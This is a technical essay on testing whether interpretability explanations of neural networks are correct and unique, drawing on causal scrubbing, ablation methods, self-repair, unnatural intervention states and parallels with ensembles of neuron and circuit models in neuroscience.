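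A researcher still has to choose which interventions to make. Asiaee's swaps in the digit network changed only the units that the reduced network kept, so the precise scores are not direct evidence about the other 256. A test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small has a similar limit. Asiaee gave the network a corrupted prompt and restored chosen attention heads to their values on the original prompt. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent of the original performance on average, but restoring 3 recovered 96.4 per cent. The high score for 13 heads is therefore weak evidence that the other ten belong in the circuit, and even weaker evidence that the heads outside it do nothing.

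### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that covers kept and omitted parts together. The test lists the changes that should not matter if the explanation is correct, then makes as many of them as possible at once.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D outputs whether at least one check succeeded. The third number and component C are supposed to be irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the test may replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. It may replace C's activation with its activation on any input.

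The test works backwards from the output. At each component, it randomly picks new inputs from those the explanation treats as equivalent, then does the same for the components that feed into it. Even A's activation therefore comes from a mixed input, with a first number above 3 and the other numbers taken from an unrelated input. If the explanation is right, the network should still perform as well as before.

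Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On the scoring scale, 100 per cent is the network's normal performance and 0 is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled at random. The first part of the explanation named three attention heads and the checks they perform, and the other two parts described how those heads get their information. The explanation became less accurate as it became more detailed. The first part scored 88 per cent with the second, 84 per cent with the third, and 72 per cent with both.

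A second explanation concerned induction heads, which help a language model continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. The usual simple account recovered 35 per cent of performance. A revised version from Redwood Research, which let the heads compare three consecutive words or word pieces instead of one and let information take several more routes, recovered 86 per cent. The test helped improve the explanation because each omitted route that mattered lowered the score.

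It is less clear what 72 or 86 per cent means. A co-author later commented that they did not really know whether such numbers showed the explanations to be mostly right or basically wrong. Redwood Research gave up this kind of work a few months after publishing the method, partly because the explanations did so badly. Another researcher replied that an explanation of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up well. The results seem to reflect incomplete explanations of larger networks more than a fault in the test.

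The test can still pass a wrong explanation. It cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It also overrates an explanation that leaves out heads that normally work against the right answer, because scrambling those heads removes their harmful effect. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the score most. An explanation that left out the opposing heads would then lose its advantage.

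### Choosing what to put in place of an omitted part

Researchers ablate a component by overwriting its activation, usually with zero, an average or its value on another input. Redwood Research favours resampling, which uses the value from a randomly chosen input. It reasons that people who call a component irrelevant usually mean that it carries no information the task needs, not that the network would work just as well if the component were deleted.

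A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose an omitted component outputs 1 or 3 at random, and the next component calculates $(h-2)^2$ from its output $h$. The result is always 1, so it makes no difference which value the omitted component produces. The three methods give different results:

| Replacement for $h$ | Result of $(h-2)^2$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | 4 |
| Average, which is 2 | 0 |
| Value from another input, 1 or 3 | 1 |

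Only resampling leads to the correct conclusion that the component carries no useful information. The other two methods put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

Neuroscientists face the same choice with ion channels. Blocking a channel in a model sets its conductance to zero, which also removes its steady contribution to the leak. Wybo and colleagues instead replaced the channels in the dendrites with a constant leak, which is closer to averaging. If a cell needs a channel's steady leak but not the changes in its conductance, blocking the channel could change the cell's behavior even though replacing it with a constant leak would not.

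Resampling has drawbacks too. Two omitted components might always have opposite values and cancel, but if a researcher resamples them separately, they will sometimes reinforce each other. Redwood Research avoids part of this problem by using the same random input for all the omitted parts that feed directly into a given component. The values of those parts are then consistent with each other, although they may still be inconsistent with the values of the kept parts.

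A more serious limitation is that resampling can only produce values that occur in the data. It would never reveal the backup path in Méloux and colleagues' model, because the two switches agree on every ordinary input and would still agree if their values were replaced with those from another ordinary input. Random noise reveals the path immediately. An explanation can reasonably omit the path if it only covers ordinary inputs, where the path never opens, but not if it has to guarantee the network's behaviour in new situations.

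The choice of overwriting method also affects published scores. *CircuitKIT* found that a different method reversed the ranking of circuit searches. Redwood Research argues for resampling but does not compare scores under the three methods.

Asiaee's measurements indicate how large such differences can be. The digit network with 256 units agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of a swap, and 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. For severe swaps, the measure of disagreement also mattered. One comparison gave 0.67 when Asiaee counted matching answers and 0.58 when the score used differences in probability. For mild swaps, the measures agreed to within their uncertainty. Researchers should report results for more than one method of overwriting if the choice of method changes the conclusion.

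### When the rest of the system reacts

The effect of removing a part depends on how the other parts respond, so it can be a misleading measure of what that part does. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a songbird brain area that sends signals to another song area, HVC. The birds' courtship songs deteriorated badly when Nif was briefly silenced, but birds with a permanent lesion of Nif recovered their songs without further training. Similarly, briefly silencing the motor cortex in rats disrupted learned movements that rats could still perform after permanently losing it.

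The lesions showed that Nif was not necessary for the song, although temporary silencing had suggested that it was. The silencing was misleading because it also disrupted HVC, which can function without Nif after a period of adjustment. Within days of a lesion, both HVC activity and the song had recovered.

Silencing made Nif look more important than it was, but removing an attention head from a language model can have the opposite effect, because later components may partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this "self-repair" varies from one input to another. Because the network's weights stay fixed during the test, all its compensation happens within a single run, whereas the birds needed days.

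Researchers can measure self-repair by removing a head twice, first with the later components frozen at their original activations and then with those components free to change. Suppose the margin in favor of the right answer falls by 2.0 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second. The later components have then made up for 1.5 of the loss. The first drop measures the head's direct contribution, and the second measures the net effect of removing it. A circuit that leaves the head out could be acceptable for predicting the network's answers but wrong about how the network normally produces them.

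Because parts can compensate for one another, researchers also need to test what happens when several are removed together. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals have only temporary difficulties after losing either area, but lasting ones after losing both. A researcher who tested the areas separately might leave both out of a model and wrongly conclude that the model was complete.

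Researchers can feasibly test every pair of omitted parts in a small network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the published indirect-object circuit uses 26 of them. The remaining 118 form 6,903 pairs but 266,916 groups of three, so as groups get larger, researchers soon have to select which ones to test, for example by looking for heads that become more active when a head in the circuit is removed.

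A recovered output doesn't prove that the original mechanism is back either. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became very similar to the originals, but some of the activity in HVC remained abnormal. Retraining a network after removing a component would raise the same problem. Recovered performance would show that a network can do the task without the component, but not that the original network did.

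Most detailed neuron models have fixed channel densities, so they have no equivalent of the birds' slow recovery. They can predict what happens soon after a drug blocks a channel, when the voltage shifts and the other channels respond, but not how the cell will adjust over the following weeks, unless the modeller adds a mechanism for it. So when a reduced model agrees with the detailed one after a channel is blocked, that is evidence only about the short-term effects.

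### States the network never visits

An intervention can also produce a pattern of activations that would never occur on any input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why this is hard to avoid in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), which are both on the circle, gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre. Given enough swaps, this can produce points outside any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

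Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produced such states in practice: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned directions, as in distributed alignment search. With each method, the resulting activations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

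The difference is often harmless. For example, moving the activations along a direction that the next layer ignores doesn't change that layer's output. In other cases, an unnatural state can make an explanation look correct for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units whose total is positive for inputs of type A and zero for inputs of type B. They turn B into A by adding the average difference between the two types' activations.

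| State | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention makes the total positive in both cases, but in the first case it does so only through the third unit, which is silent for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the average difference captures how the network recognises A. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the third unit fell silent and the total returned to zero.

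That mixture is the average of the two A states, but the network does not recognise it as A. Averages of natural activations can therefore be unnatural too, which is another reason to be cautious about ablating with an average.

Some of these effects appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a third type, C, and another signal from the context to the example. After the intervention, the network gave the expected answer, A, when that signal was below 0.75, but gave C when it was above 0.75. Without the intervention, a signal below 1 could not have produced C. Tests in a single context could easily miss this, so Grant and colleagues recommend repeating interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the altered activations are from natural ones.

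They also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to the search for a mapping. It penalises altered activations that are far from the average of natural activations with the same values of the causal variables. In a small artificial task, this cut the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The resulting mappings also worked better on groups of inputs that the search had not used. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a mild penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.

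These results are encouraging, but the improvement on new inputs has been shown only on artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues concede that a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden path. Their example suggests why, since the penalty pulls activations towards an average, and the average of the A states behaves like neither of them. It would help to check directly for units that become active after an intervention but are silent on all natural inputs.

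The same check is simpler in a neuron model, because a modeller usually knows the range of voltages and conductances that a living dendrite can reach. Holding a trunk at its resting voltage while the tip receives strong input is possible in a simulation but would almost never happen in a cell. Opening a 2-nanosiemens synapse on the trunk, however, is quite ordinary. If a reduced model fails this second test, the modeller should put the trunk back or restrict the claim to cells whose trunk synapses stay closed.

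## Checking whether other simplified models pass the same tests

More than one reduced model may pass every test, and if those models describe different mechanisms, the tests provide no basis for choosing between them. Statisticians call a model identifiable when only one set of parameter values fits the data and the modelling assumptions. Many neuron models are far from identifiable, and neuroscientists have learned to work with the whole set of models that pass. Interpretability researchers have only recently begun to count the explanations of a network that pass their tests.

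### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a small group of nerve cells that drives rhythmic movements of a lobster's stomach. In the animal, these cells fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. In the simulated circuit, seven inhibitory synapses connect three single-compartment neurons: a pacemaker and two followers, LP and PY.

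The group used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with different channel densities. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and the other three had six. They simulated every combination:

$$5\times5\times6\times5^4\times6^3=20{,}250{,}000$$

A fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. The group then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, every feature was within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters.

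These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to 100 nanosiemens, and 100 nanosiemens is enough to hold the receiving cell near the synapse's reversal potential. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

Two standard deviations is a generous margin, since it allows the rhythm's period to range from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and selected the circuits that matched each one to within 10 per cent on all 15 features. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most synapses still varied in strength over the whole range.

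Matching the rhythm more closely would therefore not reveal how strong most of the synapses are. The full set of circuits does show that the synapse from LP to PY has to be weak. Someone with only one well-fitted circuit might have noticed that this synapse was weak, but could not have known whether it had to be.

Detailed models of single cells have the same problem. *Complex Parameter Landscape for a Complex Neuron Model* (2006) compares the 20 best solutions from a search over 24 channel parameters. Some parameters varied across the whole permitted range, while others had to stay within narrower limits to reproduce the cell's activity.

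In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues use their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that real animals vary as much as these models. Some evidence supports it. Alonso and Marder (2019), in *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior and different conductance densities*, cite measurements in which individual components of the same identified neuron varied two- to sixfold. But the synapses in the simulated circuits varied far more than that, so the simulations show what could produce the rhythm without establishing what lobsters use.

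### Similar bursts, different responses

Models that behave alike can respond very differently to a change. Alonso and Marder used an automatic search to find 1,000 versions of a single-compartment model neuron that bursts about once a second and fires for about a fifth of each cycle. They then picked six with similar voltages but different mixtures of currents. Across the six, sodium conductance differs by at most 16 per cent, but A-type potassium conductance differs almost 15-fold.

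| Change to the model | Response of the six models |
|---|---|
| Cut the transient calcium conductance by 30 per cent | Three still burst, at different rates, and three fire single spikes |
| Remove the transient calcium current | All but one stop bursting and fire single spikes |
| Remove the calcium-dependent potassium current | Two kinds of response, each in about half the models |
| Remove the delayed-rectifier potassium current | Almost identical in all six |
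| Inject more than 5 nanoamperes | All fire single spikes, but they reach this state in different ways |

Cutting the transient calcium conductance by 30 per cent splits the six models into two groups. Removing the delayed-rectifier current is a much larger change, but someone who tested only that might have concluded that all six worked in the same way. Because Alonso and Marder chose the six for their different currents, the results don't show how often two of the 1,000 models would respond differently to the same change.

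In a second study, Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, tested 36 versions of the three-neuron circuit at different temperatures. Warming strengthens conductances and speeds up channels, but by different amounts for different channels. At temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius, each conductance is multiplied by

$$R(T)=Q_{10}^{(T-10)/10}$$

$Q_{10}$ is the factor by which a conductance grows when the temperature rises by 10 degrees. Each conductance had a $Q_{10}$ between 1 and 2, so warming from 10 to 25 degrees left some almost unchanged and nearly tripled others.

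The search chose $Q_{10}$ values that preserved the rhythm. Between 10 and 25 degrees, the neurons in all 36 circuits fired in the right order and at about the same points in the cycle, although the rhythm sped up. Passing the test across that whole range is much harder than passing it at one temperature, but the circuits still worked differently from one another. Above 25 degrees, some fell silent and others fired irregularly.

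The effect of removing a current also depended on temperature. In one circuit, removing the A-type potassium current destroyed the rhythm at 10 degrees but left it almost normal at 25. In another, removing the calcium-dependent potassium current only slowed the rhythm at 10 degrees but silenced the circuit at 25. For most currents, about half of the 36 circuits responded differently at the two temperatures.

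Alonso and Marder explain this by showing that the currents' roles shift gradually with temperature. The potassium current that contributes most to ending a burst may differ between cold and warm temperatures. An intervention at one temperature therefore can't establish what a current does at another, even in the same circuit.

### Conclusions from a whole set of models

One way to use such a set is to look for results that hold in every model. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 versions of the three-neuron circuit with similar rhythms and widely different conductances. They changed either all the channel conductances or all the synaptic ones at random:

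$$\bar g_i\;\rightarrow\;\bar g_i\,(1+\delta u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $\delta$ sets the size of the changes. They tried 1,000 random sets of $u_i$ for each circuit and each $\delta$. All 100 circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their channels.

This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of conductances. But the comparison was uneven for every circuit, because each has 27 channel conductances and only 7 synaptic ones. For two circuits, Fournier and colleagues also varied conductances in pairs. The rhythm survived over 49 to 61 per cent of the tested range for pairs of channels, and 62 to 94 per cent for pairs of synapses. Comparing pairs is fairer, though the channel pairs were the two largest conductances in each cell. Fournier and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply to circuits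 dominated by excitatory synapses.

### Model consensus in the barrel cortex

Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues (2026), in *An in silico framework*, turn this idea into a procedure for explaining recordings from living animals. They call its goal "model consensus". The procedure has five steps:

1. **Build many neuron models.** Modellers start with the reconstructed shape of a real cell and search for channel properties that reproduce the cell type's known responses to injected current. They then make small random changes to a successful model, keep every version that still passes, and repeat the process from those versions.
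2. **Add synapses.** A model of the surrounding tissue determines where the synapses lie and which cells they come from. Modellers scale the synapses' strengths to match measured responses to single connections.
3. **Predict the recording.** Modellers activate the synapses at rates recorded in animals under the same conditions. They keep the models that reproduce the recording they want to explain, without adjusting any parameters to improve the match.
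4. **Look for a common mechanism.** They change or remove parts of each remaining model, or reduce it to a simpler one, to find out which parts it needs.
5. **Test the mechanism in an animal.** They use the simulations to find a feasible experiment that should have the same clear effect whichever model is right, and then carry it out.

The third step distinguishes this from ordinary fitting. Millions of models may reproduce a cell's responses to injected current, but a model that does so won't necessarily predict what the cell does in a living brain.

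The group used the procedure to find out why the layer 5 cells in Bast and colleagues' whisker-touch reduction respond so quickly and to so many whiskers. Earlier experiments had suggested conflicting explanations. The first step produced 4.2 million neuron models. The models were based on the shapes of 12 cells and differed in 35 parameters.

In the simulations, the group removed the input from one type of excitatory cell at a time. Responses to neighbouring whiskers changed most when they removed the input from layer 6 cells with long horizontal axons that reach across the barrel cortex. Bast and colleagues removed the activity of these same cells from their formula's input. The simulations also predicted that silencing these cells in one whisker's column would stop layer 5 cells elsewhere from responding to that whisker, but not to others. Egger and colleagues tested this prediction in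 rats in 2020, using a drug that silences neurons, and the results matched.

This is strong evidence because the prediction was specific. If the drug had simply made the layer 5 cells less excitable, their responses to the other whiskers should have weakened too.

The evidence for consensus among the models is weaker than it may seem, because 4.2 million models passed the current-injection tests but Bast and colleagues used only seven neuron models in their whisker-touch reduction. Meulemeester and colleagues say that nobody tuned the models to the whisker responses, but Bast and colleagues had adjusted the strength of inhibition to match responses to the column's own whisker. The responses to neighbouring whiskers, which the layer 6 cells explain, are a more independent test.

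### When consensus can mislead

Agreement among models is convincing only if their errors are independent. Suppose ten models each have a 20 per cent chance of pointing to the same wrong mechanism. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is

$$0.2^{10}\approx 0.0000001$$

But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of leading them to that mechanism, the chance of a false consensus is at least 5 per cent, however many more models with the same assumption are added.

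The barrel cortex models have had this problem twice. Early versions contained only one whisker's column. They predicted responses in layers 2 and 4 but not in layer 5, because they lacked the long horizontal connections between columns. Slicing brain tissue cuts most of these connections, so data from slices would not have supplied them. In this case the models failed the third step, which alerted the group to the mistake.

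The second problem was harder to notice because the larger models passed by correctly predicting the probability, timing and tuning of the layer 5 responses. But they could not predict that some responses are bursts. To reproduce the bursts, the group had to add the finding that axons from the thalamus connect most densely to the part of the dendrite where calcium spikes begin. All the earlier models had these synapses in the wrong place, and nobody found the error until someone compared a different feature of the response.

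The models also share the assumption that the input cells fire at recorded rates and don't affect one another, so removing one group leaves the rest unchanged. In a living brain, silencing the layer 6 cells could also reduce the activity of other cells that excite layer 5. So the rat experiment shows that the layer 6 cells are necessary for the response, but it doesn't prove that they act only through their direct connections.

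Because the search moves outwards in small steps from models that already work, it could also miss a separate group of good models if the only way to reach them is through bad ones. Starting from several unrelated models would help.

### Counting explanations of a tiny network

Interpretability researchers have examined the same problem in networks small enough to search almost completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to calculate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

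In the first, they tried every possible circuit and kept the 85 that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network deleted. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose, for example, that for inputs $a$ and $b$, one unit's activation is $u=2a+b$ and another's is $v=a+2b$. The researcher has to decide which activations count as "on".

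| Inputs $a$, $b$ | $u$, $v$ | On if above 1.5 | $u$ on above 0.5, $v$ on above 2.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Neither | Neither | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | $v$ | $u$ | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2, 1 | $u$ | $u$ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 3 | Both | Both | 0 |

The two pairs of thresholds give different algorithms, and both fit every row. With the first pair, the units record $a$ and $b$, and the network checks whether exactly one is on. With the second pair, $u$ records whether at least one input is on, $v$ records whether both are, and the network checks that the first is true and the second is false.

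In the second approach, Méloux and colleagues started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Excluding mappings that another perfect mapping made redundant, they found 159 with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

| Criterion | What passed in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit gives the same answers as the network | 85 circuits |
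| The logic gates fit the units' activations | About 536 interpretations per circuit |
| Interchange intervention accuracy is perfect | 159 mappings, covering both algorithms |

Choosing the smallest explanation did not settle which one to accept either. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first approach, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping under the second. Training a network to calculate several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

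They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. But both explanations are partly right if the network contains two working copies of the algorithm, like the parallel circuits in Wang and colleagues' example. XOR also has only four possible inputs, ignoring the small amounts of noise in training, so each variable can be tested on only 16 pairs of base and source inputs. That leaves few chances to catch a wrong explanation.

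The study also didn't test every available criterion. It required circuits to give the right answers but not to account for the parts they left out. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding the second requirement, and Wang and colleagues' completeness test is one way to check it. The study's results are strong evidence that output agreement and perfect interchange accuracy don't identify a unique explanation, but they don't show that stricter tests would also fail to identify one.

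### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Some researchers would say this doesn't matter. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss without fully adopting, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Wu and colleagues argued partly along these lines when they defended learned mappings against the charge that they create "interpretability illusions". Physicists also use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

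The comparison with physics works only when the rival explanations agree on every prediction. Two circuits in different parts of a network usually imply different results when someone deletes particular units. Someone who only wants to predict ordinary answers may not need to know whether a second circuit can produce the same behaviour, but a researcher who wants to remove a harmful behaviour by deleting its circuit does.

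Researchers can rely on a result without having a unique explanation, but only if all the explanations that pass the tests agree about it. To check this, they need to know what the other explanations are.

### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare interpretations without writing them down. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The comparison is therefore between two families of networks and doesn't depend on which of many possible circuits a researcher found.

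The test starts by altering components outside each network's circuit, which should produce variants with the same interpretation. It then checks whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. "More like" means that a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other more accurately. Each of $n$ rounds makes this comparison once for each network. If the network's own variant is closer in $s$ of the $2n$ comparisons, the score, called congruity, is

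$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

100 rounds give 200 comparisons. If the network's own variant is closer in 100 of them, the test doesn't distinguish the two families and the score is 1. If it is closer in 130, the score is 0.7, and if it is closer in all 200, the score is 0.

This measure separated sorting networks from counting networks in the permutation task. Sun and Toneva also applied it to language models that choose the right name in a sentence about giving. Earlier studies had found one circuit shared by two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one shared by the Pythia models. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could interpret a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion.

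A middling score is harder to interpret. GPT-2's process for predicting ordinary next words scored 0.48 when compared with its process for naming parts of speech. That is slightly higher than the sorting algorithms' average of 0.43, even though the two GPT-2 tasks are very different. Two Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, for reasons that Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

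They prove that the distance between two interpretations has an upper limit of the form

$$d_{\text{interpretations}}\;\le\;\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{activations}}+\text{error terms}$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much networks with the same interpretation can differ. A very abstract interpretation fits many different networks, so its $\kappa$ is large and the limit is not very informative.

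The test also needs a circuit for each network, because researchers must know which components they can alter without changing the interpretation. If they find only one of several working circuits, they may damage another part of the mechanism when they make the variants. Even a reliable score would show only that two networks share an interpretation, so researchers could not use it to choose among the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network.

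### Keeping rival explanations and separating them

Interpretability researchers can easily copy the practice of keeping every model that passes. They could repeat the search with different prompts, starting points and methods, and keep all the circuits that meet a threshold set in advance, instead of publishing only the best circuit from one search. They could then report how many passed, which components occur in all of them, and which predictions they share. In large networks, the searches would find only a sample of the possible circuits, so the number that passed would be a minimum for how many exist.

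Researchers should vary the assumptions behind their searches as well as the random starting points. Circuits built from the same sparse autoencoder may agree because they all use its features, just as the early barrel cortex models all left out the connections between columns. The comparison should therefore include circuits that use other features or other methods of overwriting activations.

The next step is to choose interventions on which the surviving explanations disagree. In the made-up XOR example, suppose the rest of the network outputs 1 when exactly one of $u$ and $v$ is above 1.5. A researcher could copy $u$ into a run with inputs (0, 0) from either of two other runs:

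| Source of $u$ | First interpretation predicts | Second interpretation predicts | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As in the network that added three numbers, only some swaps distinguish between the two interpretations. Copying $u$ from (1, 1) supports both, while copying it from (0, 1) rules one out.

Well-chosen tests can shrink a large set quickly. If every test had two possible results and eliminated half of the remaining explanations, 16 tests would be enough to reduce 45,543 explanations to one, since

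$$\log_2 45{,}543\approx15.5$$

Real tests won't divide the set so evenly, and some explanations may predict the same result for every intervention anyone can perform. Researchers can reasonably treat those as equivalent in practice. If every explanation fails at least one test, the search left out the right one.

This approach should work better for artificial neural networks than for neurons. A neuroscientist may need months to run one of these experiments in animals, and each animal's circuit is slightly different. An interpretability researcher can run thousands of interventions on the same network that all the explanations describe. But the lesson from the temperature experiments still applies. An intervention that separates two explanations on one kind of prompt may not separate them on another, so researchers should repeat the deciding tests under each condition where they plan to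 use the explanation.
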